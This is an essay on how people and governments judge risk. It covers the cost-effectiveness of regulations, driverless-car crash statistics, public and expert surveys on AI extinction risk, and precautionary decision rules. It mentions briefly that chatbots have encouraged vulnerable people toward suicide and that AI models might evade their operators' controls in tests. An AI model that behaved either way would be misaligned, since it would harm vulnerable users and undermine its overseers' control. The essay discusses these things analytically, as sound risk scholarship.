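If governments spent money where it saved the most lives, the last dollar spent on each danger would save about the same amount of life. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for about 500 life-saving measures in the United States and found nothing like this:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
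| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost billions of dollars for each year of life saved. In a second study, Tengs and John Graham looked at 185 measures that together cost the United States about $21 billion a year and saved about 57,000 lives a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most efficient measures could save about 60,000 more.

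The evidence from these studies that fear of chemicals wastes lives is weaker than it seems, though people often cite it as proof. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman pointed out that most of the environmental measures in the second study had never been adopted. Rejecting an absurdly expensive rule is a sensible decision and shouldn't count as waste. Counting only deaths also makes pollution controls look worse than they are, because the controls prevent illness and damage to wildlife as well. Money that a company saves on filters doesn't go to a vaccination programme unless a government taxes it and spends it there.

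Even so, some adopted policies look very inefficient. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi studied 150 Superfund sites in the 1990s and found that cleanup at most of the sites cost more than $100 million per cancer case prevented. Counting the prevented birth defects that Currie and colleagues later found would make the cleanups look more worthwhile, but preventing those defects would have to be worth a great deal to justify the cost at the worst sites.

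### False alarms and ignored warnings

In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and accepted only four. We would expect more of these expensive scares about harmless things if the public and its governments were too easily alarmed. The four were a disease of American maize, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the swine flu outbreak of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not occur. The vaccine gave about one recipient in 100,000 a paralysing nerve disease.

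In many of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner concluded that the danger was real or that scientists were still arguing about it. In others, the alarm had never led to regulation. This is good evidence that critics had been careless with their examples. But the 88 cases weren't a random sample of alarms, and some of the unresolved ones may turn out to be false, so we can't conclude that only 5% of alarms are false. The test also leaves out rules based on an exaggerated fear of a real danger. Reactors can melt down and babies can die in plane crashes, so neither fear counts as a false alarm under this test, but acting on either can still cause more deaths than it prevents.

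Caution has sometimes saved many people from harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more data, and soon became worried by reports of nerve damage. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States. Kelsey had only insisted that the manufacturer show the drug was safe, and hadn't predicted this harm.

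Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain began to control dust in asbestos factories in the early 1930s but didn't ban the last type in common use until 1999. Mesothelioma, one of several diseases that asbestos causes, is a cancer that can take 40 years to appear. It still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, about twice the yearly number of deaths that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to Germany's reactor closures.

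In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead additive used in petrol. The following year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee studied the additive for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

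Neither case was likely to start a cascade. The harm was slow, the products were familiar, and no one could show that a passing car had caused a particular death. Companies that profited from the products also had good reason to encourage doubt about the harm. Insulating officials from public pressure, as Kuran and Sunstein recommend, would have done little, since there was hardly any public pressure. Cost–benefit analysis might have helped. When EPA economists finally calculated the effects of removing most of the lead from American petrol, in 1985, they found that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

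## Self-driving cars and AI: judging risk without a long record

EPA economists could estimate the harm from leaded petrol in 1985 because Americans had been burning it for some sixty years. New technologies have no such record. People overestimate a technology's danger if their estimates exceed the real rate of harm, but for a new one that rate may still be unknown. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for their injury rate to be estimated fairly well, but not their death rate. Nobody has a measured rate for the worst harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI).

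### The rule of three

Suppose a new machine has completed n trials without killing anyone. Its risk per trial could still be above zero, because a machine with risk p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n trials without a death. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a death, we can be 95% confident that the risk of death per trial is below about 3 in 1,000.

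Human drivers are hard to beat in such a test because they kill so few people per mile. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was no worse. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can prove itself on injuries much sooner.

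A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars are very safe. Showing that they are slightly better than people takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with the safer cars, and chance alone sometimes produces a gap of that size. The paper also criticizes RAND and some carmakers and suppliers for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when deaths are so few.

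The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a software update can change the risk for a whole fleet overnight, so millions of safe miles with last year's software are only partial evidence about this year's. A software fault can also affect thousands of cars at the same time, unlike one driver's bad habit. In June 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

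### Injuries in driverless cars

Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that crashes per mile fell and most crashes were minor. A reader who saw only that crashes had tripled could easily conclude that the cars were getting more dangerous.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. These are the approximate numbers of crashes that its published differences imply:

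| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The company has a stake in the result, but an outside study also found large reductions. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the study, which was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

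Deciding which crashes an ordinary driver would report takes some guesswork. But at the human rate there would have been about 200 crashes over the same distance, so errors in that guesswork could explain the whole difference only if the researchers had missed well over 100 reportable Waymo crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

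Both comparisons leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

The human injury rate in the table includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is harder to correct for. A sober, careful person gains less by switching to a driverless car than the table suggests, but researchers can't calculate such people's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by the insurer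 Swiss Re and Waymo came a little closer by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

### Deaths in driverless cars

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would therefore barely have shown whether Waymo's cars were safer, and they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into the path of a Waymo, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it thinks it has driven too few miles for a meaningful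 comparison.

The count of serious crashes gives some indirect evidence about Waymo's death rate, because it includes fatal crashes. Waymo had only three serious crashes, and all three would have had to be fatal for its death rate to come near the national one, so its rate is probably lower. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't obtain a police report.

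Who caused the crashes matters for judging the software, but less for judging the danger to passengers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 of the worst crashes from an earlier period. The crash most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off.

### How much safer people want them to be

Many people want driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers before they accept them. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic deaths. Some participants judged driverless cars and others judged ordinary ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable, and about half of the participants wanted the risk to be a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than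 the human rate. If deaths followed the same pattern, Waymo would meet the first standard but not the second.

In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high safety demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed these demands partly to a dislike of relying on algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone with that belief could accept Waymo's statistics and still expect to be safer driving themselves. Most people can't be much safer than the typical driver, so many of these people must be overestimating their own driving.

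Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause. But people might reasonably want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, even if they judge the crash rates correctly. Passengers give up control, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with the cars, and a fault can spread through a whole fleet.

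Requiring a safety margin can also lead to deaths if it delays self-driving cars. About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, so replacing every human driver with a self-driving system that was 20% safer would save about 7,300 lives a year. RAND researchers modelled the choice and found that introducing slightly safer cars early usually prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

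Trust in AI may matter more to these judgments than general worry about it. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups based on their answers. People's opinions about whether AI would drive better than humans depended on how much they trusted it, not on how concerned they were. The most alarmed group, 29% of the sample, also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious problems where they lived. This could reflect a general outlook, as Douglas and Wildavsky would expect, or a habit of choosing the strongest answer to every question.

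### What the public and specialists think of AI

Specialists are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. For a report published in 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI researchers. Among the researchers, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups agreed more about regulation, and more than half of each feared the government would do too little.

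Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They asked whether AI's overall effect on society was positive or negative, on a five-point scale:

| Share who answered "negative" | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Effect now | 83% | 46% |
| Effect in the future | 77% | 51% |

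They also found that 56% of the public saw no overall benefit in any of the areas listed, including healthcare and research, compared with 21% of practitioners. Both groups worried most about false and unreliable information.

The researchers recruited participants through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys, so the percentages may differ greatly from those for any country's population. Still, about half of the practitioners expected their own field to do more harm than good, while most of Pew's specialists were optimistic. The questions and countries differed, but the answer may also depend on which specialists researchers ask, as with the toxicologists in industry and universities.

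These surveys measure general attitudes. A person could expect AI to have a bad effect because of lost jobs, fake videos or human extinction, and respondents did not have to say how likely any of these was. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. It also found that people tended to support AI that helped doctors make diagnoses and to distrust AI used in surveillance, so a single figure for "fear of AI" can combine quite different opinions.

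A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question to people at a Harvard book talk, but asked them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued that advanced AI was likely to kill everyone, and Kestin raised objections.

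Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The shift is more informative, because about an hour of discussion changed newcomers' estimates considerably though the world had become no more dangerous. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, found disaster easier to imagine, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

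### Recorded harms and unprecedented ones

Researchers can begin to count some harms from AI, such as crashes, false medical advice and faked videos. Loakman and Lin cite cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to make unsupported medical decisions or to take their own lives. Each case may be evidence of a serious fault, but the cases don't show how often chatbots cause deaths. By 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Around 700,000 people die by suicide each year, so if ChatGPT users had an average suicide rate, tens of thousands of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use it. They would also have to count the people it persuaded to seek help, who rarely appear in news reports or court cases.

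This method doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI hasn't caused a global disaster in the four years since. If we treat each year as a separate trial with the same risk, four is too few for the shortcut of 3 ÷ n, but the full formula gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53% a year

The clean record therefore rules out almost nothing. The evidence is weaker still because the systems of 2026 can do much more than those of 2022 and increasingly act without supervision. In the case of extinction, people would always see a clean record, because no one would be alive after an extinction to observe it.

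The lack of a base rate doesn't show that the danger is large or small. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 50% and someone who puts it at one in a million both have to rely on arguments about how AI systems work, how people will use them and whether safeguards will hold. Before any nuclear reactor had melted down on a large scale, engineers also had to estimate the risk indirectly, by working out how often each part might fail, but they had records for the pumps and valves.

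### The argument that fear of AI is a bias

Some writers think alarm about AI is part of a familiar pattern in which people panic about each new technology. The policy researcher Adam Thierer described this pattern in a paper about the internet, which Kiesling summarises in *How Fear Affects Policy*. Thierer defined a "technopanic" as a moral panic about a particular new technology. He argued that politicians and interest groups encourage such panics through "threat inflation", exaggerating the harm to children or society to win support for rules. He preferred to let people adapt through education, experiment and trial and error. Kiesling traces such fears to predators, much as the mismatch hypothesis does.

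This is a useful warning about how debates go wrong, but Thierer's examples, mainly online child safety, violent media, privacy and cybersecurity, can't show that a later fear about a different technology is false. To use past panics as evidence, we would need a fair list of warnings about new technologies and a count of how many proved right. Hansen and Tickner's review suggests that critics of regulation have been too quick to call warnings false alarms. Trial and error also depends on being able to recover from the errors, which would be harder for some feared outcomes than for others.

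*Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist's 2017 essay in Quillette, gives a more specific evolutionary explanation for the fear of AI. Strangers were often a danger to early humans, so natural selection would have favoured people who became wary at small signs of an unfamiliar mind, such as tracks or an abandoned camp. Strangers who seemed more capable would have been more frightening. The essay argues that this is why people fear aliens and ghosts, and that they now view AI with the same suspicion. It adds that intelligence doesn't make an animal aggressive, since a panda is cleverer than a wasp but less aggressive, and that people will design AI to serve them, much as they bred dogs.

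The violent deaths among the Hiwi and the Ache give the first step some support. But ghosts and aliens are examples chosen to fit the theory, and nobody has shown that the same response causes fear of AI. Loakman and Lin also note that growing numbers of people turn to chatbots for therapy, which is evidence against a strong instinctive distrust of unfamiliar minds.

The essay also predicted that human-like AI was unlikely "in the next few decades" and said that programs resembling the nervous system could do almost nothing. Such programs, called neural networks, have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and contributed new results in theoretical physics. The essay's claim that AI will have whatever character its makers choose looks doubtful, because chatbots have encouraged suicide, which no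 company wanted. A machine can also be dangerous without being aggressive, like the Waymo cars that drove into construction sites.

### Replies, and what would settle the matter

Correctly explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A villager in the Sundarbans may have inherited a readiness to fear tigers, and tigers do kill people there. If people would fear AI equally whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of either danger or safety, and judging the risk would require examining the machines themselves.

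Defenders of the concern also point out that many specialists share it. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the concern. The specialists' agreement is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because they have never had the chance to check such predictions against results, and the geotechnical engineers did badly even on an ordinary embankment. Career choice may also bias the mix of opinions among specialists, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building it or may join the field to make it safer.

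Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, cites research showing that people who live on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. When dams stopped the small floods, people felt safe and took fewer precautions, so the rare large floods did enough damage to raise average yearly losses. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction in the same way because they have never experienced one. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a lack of examples, but it applies equally to every disaster that hasn't happened, so it can't show which ones are possible.

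Those who call the fear a bias would have to show that people base their estimates on the wrong things. Researchers could describe an AI system with the same abilities and test results to everyone, but give it a human voice and name in only one version. The essay's theory would gain support if people thought the human-like version was much more likely to cause a disaster, and lose support if their estimates depended mainly on the system's abilities and test results. Critics of the fear would also need evidence that the systems are safe, for example that they keep following instructions when they have both the opportunity and a reason not to.

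Those who think disaster is likely would have to list the steps that lead to it and give evidence for each. A story with seven steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 48% chance of coming true, though people tend to judge such stories by how plausible each step sounds. Yudkowsky makes the same point about reassurances. If safety depends on seven safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working, there is only a 48% chance that all of them will work.

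Both sides could also predict smaller, nearer-term events, such as how often a new model will evade its operators' controls in a specified test. Researchers could score these predictions over several years. Good scores wouldn't prove that someone was right about extinction. But a person who repeatedly predicted serious failures that didn't occur, or failed to predict ones that did, would have good reason to revise their estimate of extinction risk.

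## When a small chance of disaster should guide policy

Governments often have to decide about a technology before anyone has a record of predicting it well. Even people who agree on the odds can disagree about what to do, because several reasonable methods of making the decision differ, mainly in how much weight they give to a terrible but unlikely outcome. Governments also have to decide how to respond when the public fears something that experts consider harmless.

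### One technology and several rules

Suppose that a new technology would probably save 10,000 lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The government can allow it, ban it or require a safeguard. The safeguard makes a disaster ten times less likely but also makes the technology slightly less useful:

| Option | If all goes well | If disaster strikes | Chance of disaster | Expected lives saved |
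|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it freely | 10,000 saved | 1,000,000 killed | 1 in 1,000 | 8,990 |
| Require the safeguard | 9,500 saved | 1,000,000 killed | 1 in 10,000 | 9,399 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected value of each option, which is the sum of its outcomes after multiplying each by its probability. For allowing the technology freely, this is

0.999 × 10,000 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 8,990

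A government that goes by expected value would require the safeguard.

Under the maximin rule, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both ways of allowing the technology could kill a million people, so the government would choose the ban. It would do the same if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, or if the technology were likely to save 900,000 lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a milder example, a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and one worth either 15 or 5. Someone using maximin would take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

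The precautionary principle is the idea that a government should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. Under the weak version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. If this version also covered public health, the makers of a potentially dangerous technology couldn't refuse a cost-effective safeguard merely because nobody had proved that a disaster was possible. But it doesn't settle whether to ban the technology.

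A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Under the strictest versions, the government would ban the technology until its makers had shown it was safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, also lists intermediate versions, such as requiring the best available safety equipment. In this example, that would lead to the same choice as comparing expected values.

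An expected-value calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. With the safeguard, the technology is worth allowing if the chance of disaster is below about 0.9%. If experts can't say whether the chance is 0.01% or 5%, the calculation can't determine whether to allow the technology.

People may also care about more than the average loss. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. He also thinks that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. The expected loss is one life. Jarvis and colleagues assumed a value of $7.9 million per life for Germany, so expected value would justify spending about that much to remove the risk. A government that spent far more would be giving large disasters extra weight.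 That could be reasonable, since a disaster that killed 100,000 people at once might also destroy the hospitals and local governments that the survivors need.

### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it rules out every option, including doing nothing. In the example, a ban would probably leave 10,000 people to die. If the government must avoid every possible threat to health, it can neither allow the technology nor ban it.

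Reducing one risk often increases another. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays useful ones. Ground-level ozone harms health, but there is some evidence that it also reduces skin cancer and cataracts. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one danger and overlook the others. They tend to mind a loss more than a missed benefit, and they often assume that nature is safe. Governments also apply precaution selectively. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

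Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that he attacked an unusually extreme version of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall and Daniel Steel point out that most versions apply only to serious harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. If the principle covered only disasters that could kill more than 100,000 people, it would forbid the technology in the example and permit the ban. This is a good reply when one danger is much larger than the other, but it doesn't help with a technology that might either cause a pandemic or prevent one.

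Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a way of making firms research the dangers of their products. A ban is then a default that good evidence can overturn. But how the principle works in practice depends heavily on how much evidence the government demands. Firms would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to show, by the rule of three, that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 per trial, and nobody should run such trials with something that might kill a million people. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of individual parts, and the government would have to say in advance what evidence it would accept.

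Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but calls it a truism. It seems to be more than that, since governments put off action on asbestos and leaded petrol for decades while they waited for better proof. Sunstein himself cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until we were sure it was a problem.

### When to plan for the worst outcome

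In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited use of maximin, drawing on the work of John Rawls. He thought the rule was reasonable under four conditions:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. People care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

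The technology in the example meets the third condition but not the first two, because we know the odds and the 10,000 lives matter a great deal. Gardiner's conditions would support a ban if the technology offered only a slightly better perfume and experts had no idea how likely a realistic disaster was. But the second condition often fails, because few disputed technologies offer so little. Nuclear reactors can replace coal plants that kill people, and Golden Rice might prevent blindness.

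The fourth condition, that the threat must be a realistic possibility, is the least controversial. Hopster notes that writers on precaution all seem to agree on it, however much they disagree about the rest. But it is hard to apply. If "realistic" means "more likely than one in a million", the decision-maker needs at least a rough probability, which is unavailable under the first condition.

The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. If we know nothing about the odds, we can treat the outcomes as equally likely and calculate the expected value. In the example, the technology would have an expected loss of 495,000 lives, so the government would ban it without needing maximin. But the answer depends on how we list the outcomes. If we divide success into ten different kinds and keep disaster as one, the chance of disaster falls from a half to one in eleven, although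 we have learned nothing.

It isn't always obvious which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that officials could treat with a chemical. Experts disagree about whether the lake would recover on its own, survive only if treated, or die either way. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Someone using maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, would leave the lake alone. But not treating the lake could turn out up to 7 points worse than treating it, while treating it could turn out at most 5 points worse than not treating it. Someone who wanted to minimise the greatest possible regret would therefore treat the lake. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that it makes little sense to rank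 precautionary principles from weak to strong.

### Repeated risks of ruin

Averages are a poor guide when a loss is permanent. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call such a loss ruin. A gambler who has lost everything can't go back to the table, and an extinct species can't recover. If a civilisation faces a 1% chance of ruin every year, its chance of surviving a century is

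0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

It has an even chance of surviving about 69 years and only a 5% chance of surviving 300.

A high average return can hide a large chance of ruin. If an investment grows by 5% in a normal year but has a 1% chance each year of becoming worthless for good, its expected value after a century is about 48 times the original sum. But there is a 63% chance that the investor will have nothing. The average is high because in the other 37% of cases the investment is worth more than 130 times the original sum. An investor can reduce this danger by spreading money across many such investments, but humanity can't yet spread itself across many planets.

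Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely bad because it is permanent, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs any benefit. They apply this only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. Critics say the same reasoning would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause other deaths, so road accidents don't threaten humanity's survival.

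The argument therefore doesn't cover most frightening risks. Sharks, kidnappers and plane crashes kill a limited number of people and society carries on, so it makes sense to average the risk over many swims or flights. Death is ruin for the person who dies, so a BASE jumper should care about the total risk of many jumps. But everyone's life is finite, and people can reasonably trade a little of it for things they enjoy. Taleb and colleagues also think ordinary cost–benefit analysis suits small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local.

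They do apply the argument to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread irreversibly. This is much less convincing, because a gene that nobody can remove from the wild isn't necessarily a threat to human survival, and they say more about how harm might spread than about how it could become total. They reply that nobody can foresee every route to disaster in a complex system, and that a record without harm is no better evidence of safety than surviving one round of Russian roulette. But one could say this about almost any innovation that spreads worldwide, so it doesn't show that these crops meet Gardiner's fourth condition.

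Sunstein's objection also applies when ruin is given an infinite cost. Banning a technology could carry a tiny chance of ruin too, if the technology might have stopped a pandemic or an asteroid. Both options would then have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs wouldn't show which was better. Comparing the chance of ruin with and without the technology would be more useful. A government would still have to decide how much to give up for a very small reduction in that chance, since few people would want to abandon modern medicine to lower it by one in a trillion.

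Taleb and colleagues say that repeated risks of ruin eventually make ruin certain. This is true if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls quickly enough. If a 1% yearly risk halved every ten years, the chance of never being ruined would be about 82%. A civilisation might therefore be wise to accept some danger now for knowledge that would make it safer later, though it would be foolish to do so merely in the hope that the risk will fall.

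They also doubt the evidence that people overreact to small probabilities, because the consequences may be worse than researchers assume. This is a fair point about pandemics or financial crises, but it can't explain probability neglect in experiments that change the odds and not the outcome.

Governments can also give rare disasters too little attention. McMillan and colleagues explain that officials who score risks by combining likelihood and impact may give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. The estimates for the catastrophe are much less reliable. McMillan's team recommends stress tests and preparations that would help in many kinds of crisis. A spare generator, for example, helps a hospital cope with a flood, a cyberattack or a solar storm, even if its managers don't know the odds of each.

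### Happyville

A government also has to decide what to do about fears that the evidence doesn't support. The economist Paul Portney described an extreme case in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). In his example, the drinking water of a town with 1,000 adults contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing cancer. Each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an activist group, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened.

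Portney asked his readers whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance was $1 million, nothing or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which suggests $1 million. He then asked them to suppose that a company had put the substance in the water and the residents had sued. He asked whether those who had answered $1 million would also make the company pay that much each year in damages.

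One answer is that policy should follow the experts' estimates and count the treatment plant's benefit as zero. *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* proposes valuing benefits as fully informed people would. The same standard would apply when people underestimate a danger, as some smokers do. The residents want to avoid cancer, and the plant wouldn't help them do that. Spent elsewhere, $1 million could save about 53 years of life at the median cost of the medical measures that Tengs and colleagues studied, although the residents might spend the money on other things, such as holidays.

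*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) again favours cost–benefit analysis, but the result depends on which costs and benefits officials count. Hansson objects that analysts usually add these up without asking who bears the costs, who benefits, or whether people chose the risk or had it imposed on them.

Fairness has little to do with the dispute in the original Happyville, because the substance is natural, nobody imposed it on the town, and the residents are wrong about what it does. The lawsuit is different because a company that puts something in people's water without asking has wronged them, even if the substance is harmless. A court could reasonably make the company stop and clean up, but the wrong wouldn't justify damages for a cancer risk that doesn't exist.

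Real disputes usually mix facts and values. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which EPA experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public was most concerned about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. People may have known too little about it, but they may also have thought that the government had a greater duty to protect them from companies than from natural hazards in their own homes. The EPA could correct a lack of knowledge by giving people information, but a question about the government's duties would need a political decision.

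### Experts, voters and fear

Sunstein's case for relying on experts implies that officials who overrule the public are doing what people would want if they had time to think it through. Dan Kahan and colleagues, who trace many disagreements about risk to people's values, doubted that careful thought would resolve them. In one experiment, people who were good with numbers better interpreted a table of results about a skin cream. When the table was about gun control, this skill helped much more if the correct answer suited their politics.

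This is a good reason not to expect everyone to agree after thinking harder. It doesn't mean officials should treat every belief about risk as a value. Voters can decide how much to spend on preventing cancer, but whether a substance causes cancer is a question of fact. Experts have no special authority to say how many deaths in one group would justify a benefit to another. They may also be wrong about the facts, so a government should publish its estimates and let outsiders check them.

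Even if the experts are right, there is still a democratic argument for Happyville's treatment plant. All the residents want it and would pay for it themselves, so the town would be forcing nobody. But if 400 of the 1,000 residents believed the experts, an annual tax of $1,000 each would make those 400 pay a total of $400,000 a year for other people's mistake. The other 600 could buy filters for their own homes instead.

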